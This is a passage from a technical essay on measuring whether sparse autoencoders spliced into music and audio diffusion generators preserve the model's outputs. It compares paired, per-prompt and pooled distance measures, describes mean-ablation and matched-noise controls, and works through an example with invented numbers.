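When the sets of outputs match but the paired outputs don't, the splice may only have changed which clip each seed produces, with the new clips as typical as the old ones. Or it may have broken the link between prompt and output, as in the example of rain and barking dogs.

In an invented example, each clip's embedding is a single number. Clips for "rain" have a mean of 2, clips for "dog barking" have a mean of −2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.

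| Effect of the splice | Paired distance, P | FAD for each prompt | FAD, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clip becomes a fresh draw for the same prompt | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The two prompts swap outputs | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| The model ignores the prompt and picks rain or barking at random | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Every seed gives the same average clip for its prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

The pooled FAD does not detect the second or third splice and barely detects the fourth. The paired distance is large for both splices that break the prompt link, but it is also twice as large for the harmless redirection as for the splice that destroyed all variety.

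Spectral distances have the same bias towards averaged outputs. Freirich and colleagues worked out how large it is in image restoration, where a program has to guess a clean image from a damaged one. If D is the smallest possible squared error, which the program reaches by guessing the average of all the possible clean images, the lowest error at Wasserstein distance w from the true distribution is

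D + (w* − w)²

for w up to w*, the distance at which the averages themselves lie. A splice that keeps the prompt but loses everything the seed determined is in the same situation. In the invented case, D and w* are both 1. Halving the spread of the clips lowers the paired distance from 2 to 1.25, at the cost of a per-prompt FAD of 0.25. So once the seed's information is gone, a falling paired distance may only mean that the clips are getting duller.

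*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compares images made from one prompt with different seeds, and images made from one seed with a single style word changed. The median squared difference between latents was about 1 when the seed changed and about 0.25 when the style word changed. On this measure, a splice that harmlessly turned every image into one that another seed could have produced would look four times as bad as a splice that altered the style the user asked for.

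### Many seeds for each prompt

An evaluator can distinguish redirection from a broken prompt link by generating many clips for each prompt with both models and comparing them one prompt at a time. Redirection leaves each prompt's distribution of clips unchanged, while a lost or swapped prompt changes it, even if the changes cancel out when clips from all prompts are pooled.

Generating one output for each of 4,000 prompts provides no information about how outputs vary within a prompt, while using 4,000 seeds on a single prompt misses any loss that affects only other prompts. A compromise is to use 200 prompts with 20 seeds each. Staniszewski and colleagues used up to 256 prompts per concept with 8 seeds each to search for influential layers in audio generators, so the amount of computation is realistic.

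Eight seeds are enough to find a consistent shift but not much more. If one number in the embedding has a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt, the difference between the two models' averages has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.5 with 8 seeds and 0.32 with 20. A shift in the same direction for every prompt will still show up in the average over prompts. Shifts in different directions cancel, so we have to square them first, and squaring turns noise into apparent damage. For each prompt, this estimate corrects for that:

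‖x̄ − ȳ‖² − (s_x² + s_y²)/n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average embeddings of the two models' clips, and s_x² and s_y² are their total variances. The result is zero on average when the means are equal. It can't detect lost variety, so it needs to be used with either a comparison of the variances or the per-prompt KAD, which responds to both differences in the means and lost variety.

Shuffling the labels "original" and "spliced" only within each prompt and recomputing the score shows how large it gets by chance. A thousand shuffles give the range to expect if the splice had no effect. As with the split-half floor, the two models need different seeds.

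### Matching the claim to the measure

Papers on SAEs make different kinds of claims, and the evidence each one needs differs too.

"This feature produced the trumpet in this clip" is a claim about one output. A researcher might test it by removing the feature from the sparse code, running the spliced model, and checking whether the trumpet disappears. If the spliced model turns the clip into a piano piece even with no features removed, the result applies to a clip that the original model never made. Testing the claim therefore requires sample-level fidelity, at least for that clip.

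Steering studies usually avoid this problem by leaving the reconstruction error in place. Surkov and colleagues did this for images in a benchmark with nine kinds of edit. They generated two images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and identified the SAE features active in the relevant part of each image. They then ran one prompt again, subtracting some of the features from its original image and adding some from the other. They measured how much the edited image differed from the original (LPIPS) and how well it matched the other prompt. SAE features allowed finer control than individual neurons or ordinary steering did. Like other steering results, this supports claims about particular features but not about the whole dictionary.

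The trumpet may also disappear for reasons unrelated to the feature, because any small perturbation can change what the generator samples. Subtracting a random direction of the same size, with the same seeds, shows how often this happens. If the trumpet disappears from 80% of clips when the feature is removed and from 60% when the random direction is subtracted, much less of the effect is due to the feature than the 80% suggests.

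Delisle and Tan also found that, in text models, a large rise in loss after removing a feature doesn't necessarily mean the model used anything corresponding to that feature. They set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction and ranked the features by how much the loss rose. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Several features were jointly rebuilding the dominant direction of the activations, with their other components canceling out. Removing one feature left some of those other components uncanceled, which caused most of the rise in loss. An important result is therefore worth repeating with a second SAE, especially at a site with massive activations.

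The claim "the dictionary captures what the model uses" is about many outputs, and it holds only if the distribution of outputs for each prompt stays the same. Matching the distribution pooled across all prompts isn't enough, because a model that ignores its prompts can do that. Matching the output for every seed isn't necessary, since a different tune from the same distribution doesn't mean that the SAE has lost anything the model has learned about music.

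Even a perfect per-prompt match is only part of the evidence, because an SAE can preserve a model's output while misrepresenting how the model computes it. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) notes that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output generally have a large reconstruction error but little effect on that output, and that they may use a different computational path through the network. A variant of these SAEs also penalizes errors in later layers to prevent this.

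The claim that the spliced model is still usable requires the least evidence. Its clips must have acceptable sound quality and match the prompt, but they don't have to be compared with the original's. This may be enough for someone who wants to steer a speech system through an SAE. But usability depends on the job. It's fine for a narrator to sound the same every time, but a music generator that returns one tune per prompt isn't usable, and CLAP scores won't reveal the problem.

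### Which level should be the default?

There is a reasonable case for sample-level fidelity. A generator with a fixed sampler is a function from prompt and noise to sound, and interpretability is supposed to explain that function. Paired tests also need far fewer clips, because sharing seeds removes most of the variation. Within the same embedding, passing at the sample level also implies passing at the other levels.

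The standard can fail a model that nobody would call different from the original. Running the original generator at lower numerical precision also introduces small errors, and some of those will make a seed produce a different clip. Researchers can measure how far lower precision moves the clips and use that as a reference. If lower precision alone moves clips 30% as far as a new seed does, a splice that moves them 35% as far has done little harm.

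The argument for usability as the default is mostly practical, since usability takes little compute to measure and relates directly to what users want. But its score rises when the autoencoder improves the generator's output, so a paper that uses it shouldn't describe the result as fidelity.

Comparing the distribution of outputs for each prompt is the best default for claims about a dictionary. It is the closest counterpart to the KL divergence in text models, which also compares what a model might produce in a given context. It does not penalize redirection, and it detects a broken link between prompt and output. However, it requires thousands of clips, and the result depends on the chosen embedding. For samplers that add noise at every step, the bound on the path KL needs no embedding, but it is often too large to be useful. The paired test is still worth running first, because a small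 P in several embeddings can make the per-prompt comparison unnecessary.

### Two controls

An SAE may score well only because it sits at a site that has little effect on the output. In the layer search by Staniszewski and colleagues, the only cross-attention layers whose average effect was at least 10% of the effect of changing the prompt for every layer were 7 and 8 in ACE-Step and 12 to 14 in Stable Audio Open. A terrible SAE in another cross-attention layer might barely change the music. Mean ablation at the same site shows how much damage was possible. If the ablation also barely changes the score, testing at that site provides little evidence about the SAE.

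The other control tests whether the SAE's errors are worse than other errors of the same size. In 2024, Gurnee reported that splicing SAE reconstructions into GPT-2 changed its next-token probabilities much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Researchers found this puzzling, and he called the errors pathological. The SAEs seemed to be making errors in the parts of the activations that matter more to the model's output.

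Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test later that year on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but argued that random directions made an unfair comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a uniformly random push goes mostly into directions that the model rarely uses. They therefore pushed along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. They also tried using artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Against these baselines the SAE errors no longer looked abnormal, although the result varied by layer. In layer 6 the artificial version did nearly the same damage as the SAEs.

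*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to perturbations towards real activations than to random perturbations. Artificial activations built from SAE features came closer to behaving like real ones but didn't match them, which is another reason to take the noise from real data.

For an audio generator, the control could go like this:

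1. At each position and denoising step, record the length of the SAE's error, ‖x̂ − x‖.
2. Take two other clips at the same step and subtract one's activation from the other's.
3. Scale the difference to the recorded length and add it to the original activation.
4. Run the rest of the generator and score the output exactly as for the splice.

The length has to match at every position, not just on average, because damage isn't proportional to error. Lee and Heimersheim found that the output barely changed for small perturbations and then changed quickly for larger ones.

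It also matters whether the noise changes from step to step. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in language models, a linear formula can predict about half of an SAE's error vector from the original activation. If this also holds in diffusion models, where activations at neighboring steps are similar, the errors will tend to point the same way at each step. Over 50 steps, errors in a constant direction add up to 50 times the size of a single error, while independent errors add up to only about 7 times. Comparing the SAE with fresh noise at every step could therefore make it look bad just because its errors are consistent. Keeping the same two donor clips throughout the generation imitates an SAE's errors more closely, and running both versions would show how much the choice matters.

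If the splice does less damage than noise of the same size, the SAE has kept the parts of the activation that matter most. If the splice does more damage, the SAE is losing something important. Equal damage means only that the SAE's errors are as harmful as random errors of that size, which can still be enough to ruin the music.

### A worked test with invented numbers

Suppose a team has trained an SAE on one layer of a latent-diffusion music generator and wants to claim that the SAE captures what that layer contributes. They choose the exact claim, the embeddings and the scores before generating anything. They also confirm that splicing the original activation back in leaves the output unchanged.

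They use 200 prompts and generate five sets of 4,000 clips:

- The original model with seeds 1 to 20 for each prompt.
- The original model with seeds 21 to 40.
- The spliced model with seeds 1 to 20.
- The model with mean-ablated activations and seeds 1 to 20.
- The model with matched noise and seeds 1 to 20.

The paired distances compare each output with its partner in the first set. The per-prompt and pooled scores use the second set as the reference, so those comparisons are between different seeds. The table's paired column gives P divided by its value between two seeds of the original model.

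| Run | Paired distance | KAD for each prompt | KAD, pooled | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, other seeds | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.34 |
| Spliced | 0.45 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Matched noise | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.34 |
| Mean ablation | 1.20 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 0.12 |

Shuffling the labels gives scores between −1.0 and 1.0 for the per-prompt KAD and between −0.2 and 0.2 for the pooled KAD. The pooled KAD is within its range, so it shows no damage from the splice, and the drop in the CLAP score looks trivial. The per-prompt KAD is clearly above its range but only 7% of the score for mean ablation, so the layer matters and the SAE preserves most of what the layer does.

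Next, the team looks at individual prompts. Twelve of the 200 have an average KAD of 30, and the other 188 average 0.3. All twelve ask for a singer. Their CLAP scores fell from 0.30 to 0.14, which accounts for the whole drop of 0.01 in the overall average. Some prompts will look bad by chance when there are 200 of them, so the team generates 20 new seeds for these twelve and gets a similar result. The team also listens to the clips and confirms that most are now instrumental.

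In the noise run, noise of the same size changed individual clips slightly more than the splice did but left each prompt's distribution intact. This suggests that the singers disappeared because the SAE has no good way to represent them, not because the generator is fragile.

A histogram of the paired distances shows that 55% of the spliced clips are almost identical to the originals, while the rest are as different as clips from a new seed. The team can therefore test claims about features in single clips by removing those features from the sparse code, but only in the matching 55%, and it should report that it selected clips this way. The general claim about the dictionary holds for instrumental prompts in the embedding the team used, but fails for vocals. The model is usable for anything except singing.

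One SAE is a small sample, however. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour (2026) found that retraining image generators with the same recipe but different seeds changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a single trained network. Dufour recommends treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive, and the rise from 7.30 to 7.34 that Huang and colleagues reported for their last block is 0.5%. That threshold may be too strict for a splice, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but the SAE has its own training seed. The team should train several SAEs of each type before saying that one type is better than another.

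The next table shows how each measure typically responds to different kinds of damage. It assumes that the set scores use the original model's clips as the reference and that the embedding separates the relevant sounds unless otherwise noted.

| Effect of the splice | Paired distance | Pooled FAD or KAD | Per-prompt KAD | CLAP score | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like a new seed (harmless) | Large | No change | No change | No change | No change |
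| Two prompts swap outputs | Large | No change | Large | Falls | No change |
| One typical clip for every seed | Moderate | Small | Large | Same or higher | No change |
| A few prompts lose an instrument | Small on average | Small | Large for those prompts | Falls for those prompts | No change |
| Faint hiss in every clip | Depends on embedding | Depends on embedding | Depends on embedding | Little change | Usually falls |
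| 1% of clips become hiss | Large if squared before averaging | FAD rises, KAD barely | Barely rises | Barely falls | Barely falls |
| Cleaner sound than the original's | Depends on embedding | Depends on embedding | Depends on embedding | Little change | Rises |
| Bad reconstruction at an unimportant site | Small | No change | No change | No change | No change |

None of the measures detects the problem in the last row. It can be detected only by running mean ablation at the same site and finding that the scores are just as good.
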